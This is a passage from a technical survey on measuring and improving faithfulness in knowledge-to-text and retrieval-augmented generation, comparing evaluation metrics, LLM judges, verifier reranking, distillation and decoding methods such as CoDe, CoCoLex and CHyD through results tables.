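Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested how well 29 automatic methods predict human ratings of whether a text correctly represents its triples. They used two sets of 100 texts. One came from the published human evaluation of WebNLG 2017. The other was new, so no metric could have seen it in training, and consisted of texts that five systems generated from triples about people and cities. Three people rated each text on a three-point scale.

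Every method compared the output directly with the triples, without human references. Huidrom and colleagues ran each method twice, once on the raw triples and once on a cleaned version in which spaces replaced symbols such as vertical bars and underscores. The table shows how the scores from nine of the methods correlate (Pearson's *r*) with the average human rating.

| Method | WebNLG 2017, raw | WebNLG 2017, cleaned | New set, raw | New set, cleaned |
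|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three language models, averaged | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| Command-r-plus (one of the three) | 0.518 | 0.214 | 0.727 | 0.729 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| SBERT (Euclidean) | 0.507 | 0.582 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.670 |
| METEOR | 0.206 | 0.379 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.097 | 0.127 |
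| InferSent | 0.372 | 0.379 | −0.148 | −0.022 |

The best methods are BLEURT, a model trained on altered sentences and human ratings, and language models that rate the text directly. SBERT, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, is nearly as good. Word-overlap metrics do badly, and InferSent, an older neural method, fails completely on the new set.

The best correlations, 0.635 and 0.733, account for only 40% and 54% of the variation in human ratings. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.635 runs from about 0.50 to 0.74, so the ranking of the leading methods is uncertain.

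Cleaning the triples cut the language models' correlation on WebNLG 2017 from 0.635 to 0.367, even though it should make the triples easier to read. Huidrom and colleagues think the models had almost certainly seen this public dataset in training, and that cleaning made it harder to tell which input and output belonged together. If so, part of the 0.635 reflects memory, and the new set is the better guide.

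The BLEU figures here are weak evidence of how BLEU performs with human references, which is how researchers normally use it. The 0.59 that Dušek and Kasner quote is a better figure for that use, but it applies to systems from 2017, whose quality varied a great deal. The ratings also cover omissions, so a high correlation does not prove that a method detects hallucinations. The 29 methods did not include FactKB or NLI models.

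### Separate scores for additions and omissions

A single score for agreement between text and triples mixes faithfulness with completeness. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, separate the two. Precision is the share of the text's facts that are in the input, and recall is the share of the input's facts that are in the text. For the three facts about John E Blaha, their definitions give these scores:

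| Output | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| John E Blaha was a fighter pilot. | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| John E Blaha, born in Houston on 26 August 1942, was a fighter pilot. | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942, was a fighter pilot and flew on the Space Shuttle. | 3/4 | 3/3 |

Precision corresponds to faithfulness, so if a system became more faithful by writing less, its precision would rise and its recall would fall.

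To train the metric, Soto Martinez and colleagues paired WebNLG texts with sets of triples they had deliberately changed, so they knew the correct precision and recall of every pair. Removing a triple from the input leaves the text with an addition, adding one leaves it with an omission, and altering one leaves it with both. They used machine translation to produce 1.77 million examples in six languages, then retrained a multilingual NLI model on them to predict the two scores.

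Native speakers then rated 50 texts in each of four languages. The metric's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.68 for precision and 0.63 for recall in English, but only 0.38 and 0.30 in Maltese. The raters agreed with each other only moderately (0.47 in English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Soto Martinez and colleagues chose the texts so that the predicted scores were spread evenly, which probably raises the correlations. Most outputs of a good generator have a precision near 1 and are much harder to rank.

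They also tested the NLI model before retraining, using Dušek and Kasner's procedure. Across seven languages, its scores had either no significant correlation or a negative one with reference-based metrics. Retraining on the task made the correlation positive, much as a task-specific verifier helped TWEAK on WebNLG. But the additions in the training data are whole extra facts, so it is unclear whether the metric would detect a text that states a relation slightly too strongly.

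### Recent language models

Priyanka and colleagues compared a fine-tuned T5-large with four recent models that received only instructions and three worked examples. A sixth system, T5-Gemma2, is a newer model that they fine-tuned by adjusting a small set of added weights. They used two editions of WebNLG and DART, a larger dataset that combines facts from Wikipedia tables with WebNLG and restaurant data. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judged faithfulness by answering three yes-or-no questions about each output:

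- Does the input support every stated fact?
- Are all names and values correct?
- Are all relations correct?

An output fails if any answer is no.

| System | BLEU, WebNLG 2017 | BLEU, WebNLG 2020 | BLEU, DART | Failures on WebNLG 2017, DeepSeek | Failures on WebNLG 2017, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 58.57 | 54.23 | 47.87 | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 55.43 | 51.45 | 45.04 | 23.2% | 16.4% |
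| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted | 55.51 | 53.99 | 45.04 | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, prompted | 53.74 | 54.85 | 43.95 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Granite-4.2-30B, prompted | 52.86 | 51.89 | 42.81 | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 51.94 | 52.08 | 41.80 | 9.2% | 3.4% |

(T5-Gemma2 and Nemotron have the same BLEU on DART down to the confidence interval, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

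Prompted models used to score far below fine-tuned ones. In 2023, GPT-3 scored 20.36 on WebNLG 2017 without examples. Prompted models now trail T5-large by three to seven points on that dataset, and Gemma-4 is slightly ahead on WebNLG 2020. The judges still find far fewer faithfulness errors in the prompted models' outputs. The fine-tuned models' outputs also fail all three of DeepSeek's questions more often. DeepSeek answered no to all three for 146 of T5-large's outputs, compared with 20 to 46 for each prompted model.

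The quality metrics barely reflect this difference in faithfulness. T5-Gemma2 and Gemma-4-31B have almost the same BERTScore on WebNLG 2017 (0.872 and 0.873), and T5-Gemma2 has the higher BLEU, even though DeepSeek flags about five times as many faithfulness errors in T5-Gemma2's outputs.

The correlations of 0.06 to 0.36 between the reference-based metrics and the judges' faithfulness scores are also much lower than the 0.59 between BLEU and human ratings in 2017. One likely reason is that the weak systems of 2017 wrote texts that were both inaccurate and badly worded, so BLEU could detect inaccuracy indirectly. Differences in BLEU mainly reflect wording when almost every text is fluent and most are faithful. The comparison is rough because the human scores come from different judges.

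### The errors that the judges miss

The judges can also be unreliable, depending on which model wrote the text. Two of the researchers manually checked T5-large and Nemotron outputs for the same 110 WebNLG inputs. On T5-large's outputs, the judges agreed with the researchers fairly well, with a kappa of 0.56 for DeepSeek and 0.75 for GLM. On Nemotron's outputs, agreement was close to chance level, with a kappa of 0.07 for DeepSeek and −0.03 for GLM.

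Detection depended on the type of error. DeepSeek flagged all ten of T5-large's contradictions and corrupted names, but the judges flagged only one of the 12 unsupported additions in the two systems' outputs. Nemotron's only faithfulness errors were additions of this kind.

On the full test set, the judges caught some additions in which the text gives a relation more meaning than the input does, such as "plays for" where the relation is "club", or "county seat" where it is "largest city".

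The human annotator judged 14 of T5-large's 110 outputs and nine of Nemotron's unfaithful, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The large gap in the judges' figures therefore comes from contradictions and corrupted names, and is weak evidence about additions. Omissions are easier to measure. Of the 11 T5-large outputs that were missing a triple, DeepSeek found ten and GLM found nine, and both named the same triples as the annotator.

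These results come from a small sample and one prompted model. The second annotator also saw the judges' explanations, which would tend to increase agreement with them, so the judges' true detection rate may be even lower. But both judges are small, fast models, and Priyanka and colleagues switched off the judges' step-by-step reasoning. A stronger judge with reasoning might find more of the additions.

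The counts allow a best-case estimate for a verifier on top of such a generator, assuming that a reranker replaces every output DeepSeek flags and that a faithful replacement is always available.

| Generator | Outputs flagged, of 110 | Flags that were correct | Unfaithful outputs before | Unfaithful outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 21 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

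The reranker removes most of T5-large's errors but needlessly replaces ten faithful texts. For Nemotron, it removes one error and needlessly replaces five faithful texts. A heavier faithfulness weight would not help, because it cannot correct for errors that the verifier misses. If DeepSeek then graded the result, Nemotron's failures would appear to fall from six to zero.

TWEAK's verifiers might do better or worse than these judges, but Qiu and colleagues tested them only with BART and T5. One of them, HVM, was trained on altered input triples, which resemble T5's contradictions more than Nemotron's additions.

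### What a sound measurement would report

A sound study of the trade-off would change only one thing at a time. It would run beam search and the verifier method with the same beam size, report results for a range of faithfulness weights, choose the final weight on separate data, and compute all BLEU scores with the same script. Priyanka and colleagues' T5-large scored 2.8 BLEU points below a published result for the same model on DART, a larger gap than the BLEU loss from HVM on WebNLG. They attribute such gaps to differences in evaluation procedure.

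The main faithfulness result would be a human count of errors that lists contradictions, unsupported additions and omissions separately. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) proposes a procedure of this kind and applies it to computer-written basketball reports. Thomson and Reiter's later paper, *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, compares three rounds of annotation of such reports by the same three people. The average number of errors was consistent from round to round, but the counts for individual systems and error types varied more. A comparison of decoding methods depends on those finer counts, so it needs written instructions, more than one annotator per text and a published figure for how well the annotators agree.

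Automatic metrics would still be useful for covering a whole test set, provided the study checks them against the human labels separately for each system. Averaging Priyanka and colleagues' kappa values over T5-large and Nemotron, for example, would have hidden the failure on Nemotron. No metric used for evaluation would also serve as the verifier. Breaking down results by number of triples would show whether a metric responds to errors or to input length.

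To assess quality, the study would report BLEU, recall or omissions, and human ratings of readability, and would include ties in the totals. On TekGen, it would also score the outputs against trimmed references.

Finally, it would report how many texts the verifier corrected and how many it introduced errors into, because the net change can be the same for a verifier that rarely acts and one that adds as many errors as it removes. These two counts also determine how many texts people need to check. If a verifier removes an error from 5% of texts and introduces one into 1%, about 290 inputs would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it removes one error per 110 texts and introduces none, as in the best case for Nemotron, the same chance would require nearly 900 inputs.

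## Ways to gain faithfulness at a smaller cost in quality

Faithful decoding lowers quality and takes extra computing time, and the two effects are connected. With HVM on WebNLG, a wider beam raised faithfulness with little further loss of BLEU but gave the verifier more candidates to check. Researchers have tried to reduce these effects by checking fewer candidates, moving the checks into training, using signals the generator already computes, and changing only the claims that fail a check.

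### How much work the verifier does

An output of 30 words, with one token per word, shows how much checking each method needs. The count rests on these assumptions:

- Reranking uses a beam of four, TWEAK's size on WebNLG.
- The critic works with greedy search and checks the five likeliest next words, as Lango and Dušek ran it.
- Look-ahead ranking keeps four partial texts and checks the five likeliest next words of each, the limit that Wan and colleagues used. That makes 20 candidates per step. Every provisional completion ends at word 30.

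| Method | Verifier calls | Words the generator predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0 | 120 |
| Reranking finished candidates | 4 | 120 |
| Critic at every word | 150 | 30 |
| Look-ahead with HVM | 600 | 8,820 |
| Look-ahead with NLI-B+F | 1,200 | 8,820 |

HVM needs half as many calls as NLI-B+F because it reads the backward and forward hypotheses in one pass. The larger expense is the generator's own writing. At step *t* it completes 20 candidates, each with 30 − *t* words to go, which adds

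$$20 \sum_{t=1}^{30} (30 - t) = 20 \times 435 = 8{,}700$$

words to the 120 of the beam search itself. An output twice as long needs twice as many verifier calls but about four times as much provisional text. A beam of 15 would raise the totals for HVM to 2,250 calls and about 33,000 words.

Running time grows more slowly than these counts because a graphics processor (GPU) handles many candidates at once. In Wan and colleagues' tests on XSum, lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, only about four times as long as reranking. Such timings depend heavily on the set-up. Wan and colleagues also report 33 hours for lookahead on XSum, which is about ten seconds per summary if that run covered only the 11,334 test articles.

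### Moving the checks into training

Qiu and colleagues suggest using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, to reduce the computation TWEAK needs. Wan and colleagues had already tried distillation for summarization. Their teacher, the fine-tuned BART-large with reranking or lookahead, wrote a summary of every training article. The student was a fresh BART-large, trained with a loss that gave equal weight to predicting the human reference and predicting the teacher's summary. After training, the student wrote summaries using greedy search and no verifier.

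The student has to learn from the texts that reranking and lookahead choose, because these methods change only which text the program picks, not the generator's probabilities. Ordinary distillation would not work here, because it trains the student to copy the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

| Model on XSum | Decoding | Seconds per summary | DAE error rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
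| Original | Greedy | 0.39 | 65.35% | 36.16 |
| Teacher | Reranking | 0.77 | 56.33% | 36.46 |
| Its student | Greedy | 0.47 | 58.78% | 36.59 |
| Teacher | Lookahead | 3.00 | 52.50% | 35.91 |
| Its student | Greedy | 0.49 | 58.02% | 36.52 |

(The reranking teacher chose summaries by BERTScore against the source alone, so its error rate is higher than the 51.48% that the composite metric reached.)

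The lookahead student keeps 57% of its teacher's reduction in errors and takes a sixth of the time. Both students also score slightly higher on ROUGE-L than the original model with greedy search, so one round of distillation improved faithfulness with no measured loss in quality. However, all of this evidence comes from automatic metrics, and FactCC did not improve for either student. Distillation also requires more computation up front. Generating the lookahead summaries took ten hours on eight GPUs and training the student took five more, 120 GPU-hours in total. The student saves 2.51 seconds per summary, so it makes up for that time after about 170,000 summaries.

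A student can also be the teacher for the next round. Wan and colleagues repeated the process with reranking for five rounds, and each student again generated text with greedy search.

| Round | DAE error rate | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L lost per point of error removed in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.78% | 36.59 | |
| 2 | 54.01% | 35.95 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 50.66% | 35.09 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 47.83% | 34.32 | 0.27 |
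| 5 | 45.85% | 33.60 | 0.36 |

The trade-off returns after the first round. Each later round removes fewer errors than the one before, while ROUGE-L keeps falling by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Repeating the selection with the same metric works much like raising the faithfulness weight. The third student scores almost the same as lookahead with beam search, with an error rate of about 50% and a ROUGE-L of about 35. Distillation reached this result with much less computation but did not improve the trade-off. Some of the ROUGE-L loss may be harmless, since most XSum references contain hallucinations, but human raters did not evaluate any of the students.

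### Rewarding new wording

A system can become more faithful simply by copying its source. Wan and colleagues tried to counter this by changing what the lookahead score rewards. They replaced the faithfulness metric *h* with a mixture:

$$h(\hat{y}, x) = 0.75 \cdot \text{BS-Fact}(\hat{y}, x) + 0.25 \cdot \text{MINT}(\hat{y}, x)$$

BS-Fact is the BERTScore of the summary against its source, and MINT measures how far the summary's wording departs from the source. On the 200 XSum articles from the human evaluation, the mixture made summaries less like copies of their sources but slightly less faithful.

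The new MINT term may not account for all of the reduction in copying. Wan and colleagues kept the overall weight *w* at its earlier value, 55 for XSum, so the effective weight on BS-Fact fell to about 41. That lower weight alone would probably have reduced copying. Raising *w* to 73 would restore the old weight on BS-Fact and isolate the effect of MINT.

A similar term might help TWEAK avoid stiff phrases like "the location of the assembly of" the Aston Martin, which followed the relation label too closely. For triples, the term would have to reward new wording only for the relations, since the text should copy names and dates.

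### Mixing predictions with and without the source

Some recent methods use the generator's own calculations instead of a separate verifier. Tests of these methods covered dialogue, legal texts, summaries and question answering, but not triples.

One family runs the generator twice at each step, once with the source and once without it. If ℓ is the logarithm of a word's probability, the combined score is

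$$\text{score}(y_t) = \kappa \, \ell_{\text{with}}(y_t) + (1 - \kappa)\, \ell_{\text{without}}(y_t)$$

At κ = 1 this is ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding sets κ above 1, which subtracts what the model would have written from memory. CoDe, the method in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025), instead keeps κ below 1 so that the model's own phrasing has more influence.

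In the Dublin example, the generator gives "capital" a probability of 0.48 and "largest" 0.38 when the triple is in the input. Suppose it gives them 0.90 and 0.05 without the triple. The table shows the scores as products of probabilities, before rescaling.

| Method | κ | Score of "capital" | Score of "largest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDe's mixing step | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
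| Context-aware decoding | 2 | 0.26 | 2.89 |

Subtraction strongly favours the supported word here, and mixing makes the error more likely.

CoDe has two safeguards against this. It recalculates κ for every word, and κ rises when the model is more confident with the source than without it, or when the two sets of probabilities differ widely. When the model is equally confident with and without the source, κ never drops below 0.75. CoDe then reranks the four best words. The mixed probability makes up 40% of the new score, and the other 60% rewards words whose internal representation resembles that of a word in the source, or for which the model attends strongly to the source.

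Yang and colleagues tested CoDe mainly on conversations in which each reply should be based on a given passage. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat on the FaithDial dataset. Diversity measures how varied the wording is. "Free use" is high when a reply uses a lot of the passage but takes it in short pieces instead of copying long stretches.

| Decoding | Entailment score | Judged faithful | Diversity | Free use | ROUGE-L |
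|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 28.5 | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Beam search | 31.3 | 89.3% | 30.8 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Nucleus sampling | 23.4 | 79.7% | 35.6 | 34.3 | 24.5 |
| Context-aware | 32.1 | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| CoDe | 32.4 | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 | 29.3 |

Nucleus sampling, which picks randomly among the more likely words, gives varied but unfaithful replies, while context-aware decoding gives faithful replies that copy a lot. CoDe equals or beats both on faithfulness and diversity. Five annotators compared replies to 200 test inputs. They preferred CoDe 1.5 times as often as greedy search for naturalness and found it more faithful than every alternative.

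An ablation of CoDe suggests that its gain in faithfulness comes from the reranking step, a soft form of verification, while mixing mainly keeps the replies from copying. Without reranking, faithfulness was about the same as with greedy search. Without mixing, faithfulness was as high as for the full method and diversity fell by only half a point, but free use fell by 2.6 points.

The claim to have broken the trade-off does not hold for every model tested. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L was 0.2 points lower than with greedy search, and free use also fell, by 2.6 points for Mistral. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the entailment score rose by 4.2 points with 3 billion parameters, 3.6 with 7 billion and only 0.3 with 14 billion, so larger models may benefit less.

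### Copying when the generator is unsure

Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, use copying instead of subtraction. As the model reads the source, the program stores its internal state at each word together with the word that comes next. While writing, it looks up the stored states closest to the current one, and the words that followed them form a second set of probabilities, *p*_copy. The final probability is

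$$p(y_t) = c_t \, p_{\text{model}}(y_t) + (1 - c_t)\, p_{\text{copy}}(y_t), \qquad c_t = \exp\left(-\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}\right)$$

Here *H*ₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many words, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The program also smooths *c*ₜ over recent steps. In the Dublin example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, *c*ₜ is about 0.9, so "largest" would become more probable than "capital" only if it received at least 85% of the copying probability. Copying can change which word is chosen when the top candidates are close in probability, but it rarely does so when the model is confident.

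Santosh and colleagues compared the method with context-aware decoding on five legal datasets. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B as automatic scores out of 100, with faithfulness first and fluency second.

| Dataset | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware | CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD, contract clauses | 76.3 / 82.1 | 79.6 / 80.4 | 81.0 / 81.8 |
| OALQA, Australian law | 59.9 / 79.8 | 59.0 / 78.3 | 60.9 / 79.9 |
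| ObliQA, financial regulations | 90.8 / 75.4 | 89.7 / 70.2 | 96.0 / 74.4 |
| AQuAECHR, human-rights judgments | 89.7 / 74.7 | 89.3 / 72.3 | 92.3 / 80.5 |
| CLERC, US case law | 74.0 / 77.3 | 66.4 / 74.4 | 79.5 / 77.9 |

Context-aware decoding reduced fluency on all five datasets, and again with a second model trained on legal text, by up to 14 points. It clearly improved faithfulness only on CUAD, where the answers are short. One likely reason is that subtraction can promote very improbable words. A word with a probability of 1% with the source and 0.01% without it would score 1.00 at κ = 2, well above "capital" in the Dublin table, and a long text has many points at which such a word could be chosen.

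CoCoLex raised faithfulness in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and its largest loss of fluency was one point. It took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with about 1.7 times for context-aware decoding. In a small human check, one legal expert graded answers to 25 questions on a five-point scale and gave CoCoLex 4.44 for faithfulness against 4.24 for ordinary decoding, a difference of five points in total over the 25 answers. Copying also does unusually little harm to quality in law, where texts repeat fixed phrases and readers want the exact wording.

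### Forcing exact quotation

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents CHyD, a method that makes copying evidence a hard rule and is designed for fields such as aircraft maintenance. The prompt tells the model to put evidence in square brackets. Once the model writes an opening bracket, the program gives zero probability to every word that would neither continue an exact passage from the source nor close the bracket. After the bracket closes, the model writes freely again.

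When asked who could now become an air traffic controller, a model with the same prompt but no constraint quoted "anyone in the general public", although the source has only "anyone". With CHyD, the model quoted "anyone". Across four test settings, the share of quotations that occur in the source rose from 0.84 to 1.00 with Llama-3.1, from 0.64 to 0.99 with Mistral-Nemo and from 0.87 to 1.00 with Qwen3. The few failures seem to have happened when a single token contained both the opening bracket and the next letter, so the constraint never started.

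The constraint lowered ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.002 with Llama-3.1, the figure that Signé and colleagues highlight. It lowered the score by 0.011 with Qwen3 and raised it by 0.009 with Mistral-Nemo. The constraint also slowed decoding on long sources. On a set of medical questions, an answer took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the constraint and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without it.

The rule produces the nearly perfect score for exact quotation, so that score is little evidence that the model quoted the right passage. The overlap between the quotations and the correct answers (F1) did not improve for any of the three models, and for Qwen3 it fell from 0.516 to 0.492. The rule also does not protect the text outside the brackets from hallucination.

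### Repairing the finished text

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, correct finished answers instead of changing decoding. They used RAGTruth, a benchmark in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of the benchmark's 2,700 test answers. A program split each flagged answer into claims, about nine on average, and a verifier estimated the probability that the source supports each one. If the probability was below 0.5, the program deleted the claim, replaced it with a fragment of the source, or had a language model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the program tried a simpler repair, with deletion as the last resort.

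One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supports only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed the prison term along with the arrest date, while rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison."

| Result | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
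| Answers judged to contain a hallucination | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

The judge here is Llama-3.1-70B. Deletion kept 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%, so there is still a trade-off, now between removing errors and keeping content. Two other judge models ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the size of the effect differed widely. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure fluency, and some repairs clearly harmed the text. For example, one replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu.

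The verifier also intervened too often. Only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked. The program edited 147 (83.5%) of the 176 flagged answers that the annotators considered clean. The detector had not flagged another 1,581 clean answers, so the edits affected about 8% of all clean answers in the benchmark.

### From documents to triples

The repair study is the closest to knowledge-to-text generation, because 578 of its 916 answers were data-to-text. But some of the inputs for those answers included prose comments, and deletion worked less well on them than on summaries and question answering. Whether any of these results carry over to triples depends on conditions that nobody has yet tested.

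Distillation should transfer most easily. Reranking or TWEAK could serve as the teacher, and any set of triples could be the input, since the teacher's texts can replace human references. The verifier would have to be right more often than wrong on those triples, because the student also learns its mistakes.

CoDe's mixing step is a worse fit for knowledge-to-text generation. When the program hides the passage in a conversation, the model can still answer the user's last remark. In knowledge-to-text generation, the triples are the whole input, so without them the model can only continue from memory, which is where many hallucinations come from. Mixing would be safe only where the model's memory agrees with the triples. Context-aware decoding is more suitable because it favors words that the triples make more likely, and it may not harm WebNLG's short texts as it harmed long legal answers.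 But a fine-tuned BART or T5 has never had to write without triples, so its predictions without them may be poor.

CoCoLex depends on the generator having low confidence when it is about to make a mistake. Confidence may be low for garbled names, such as "Guran Ataturk" for Nurhan Atasoy, and copying would correct those. It is less likely to be low when newer models add plausible details that are not in the input. Copying from triples would also make the output more likely to repeat the wording of relation labels.

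Quoting names and values exactly from the data would keep them correct, but a sentence could still get the relations between them wrong, for example by swapping a parent company with its subsidiary. Exact quotation could also make the text awkward, such as by giving a ship's length as 125,800 millimetres where a writer would put 125.8 metres.

Repair suits unsupported additions because deleting them loses nothing that the triples require. But deleting a contradiction turns it into an omission unless the program writes the correct fact in its place. The benefit also depends on how many outputs contain errors. About 35% of RAGTruth's test answers contain errors, and the program edited 726 faulty answers and 147 clean ones. Priyanka and colleagues manually checked Nemotron's outputs and found about 8% unfaithful. If the detector and verifier worked equally well there, the program would edit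 about 63 faulty texts and 77 clean ones in every 1,000 outputs.
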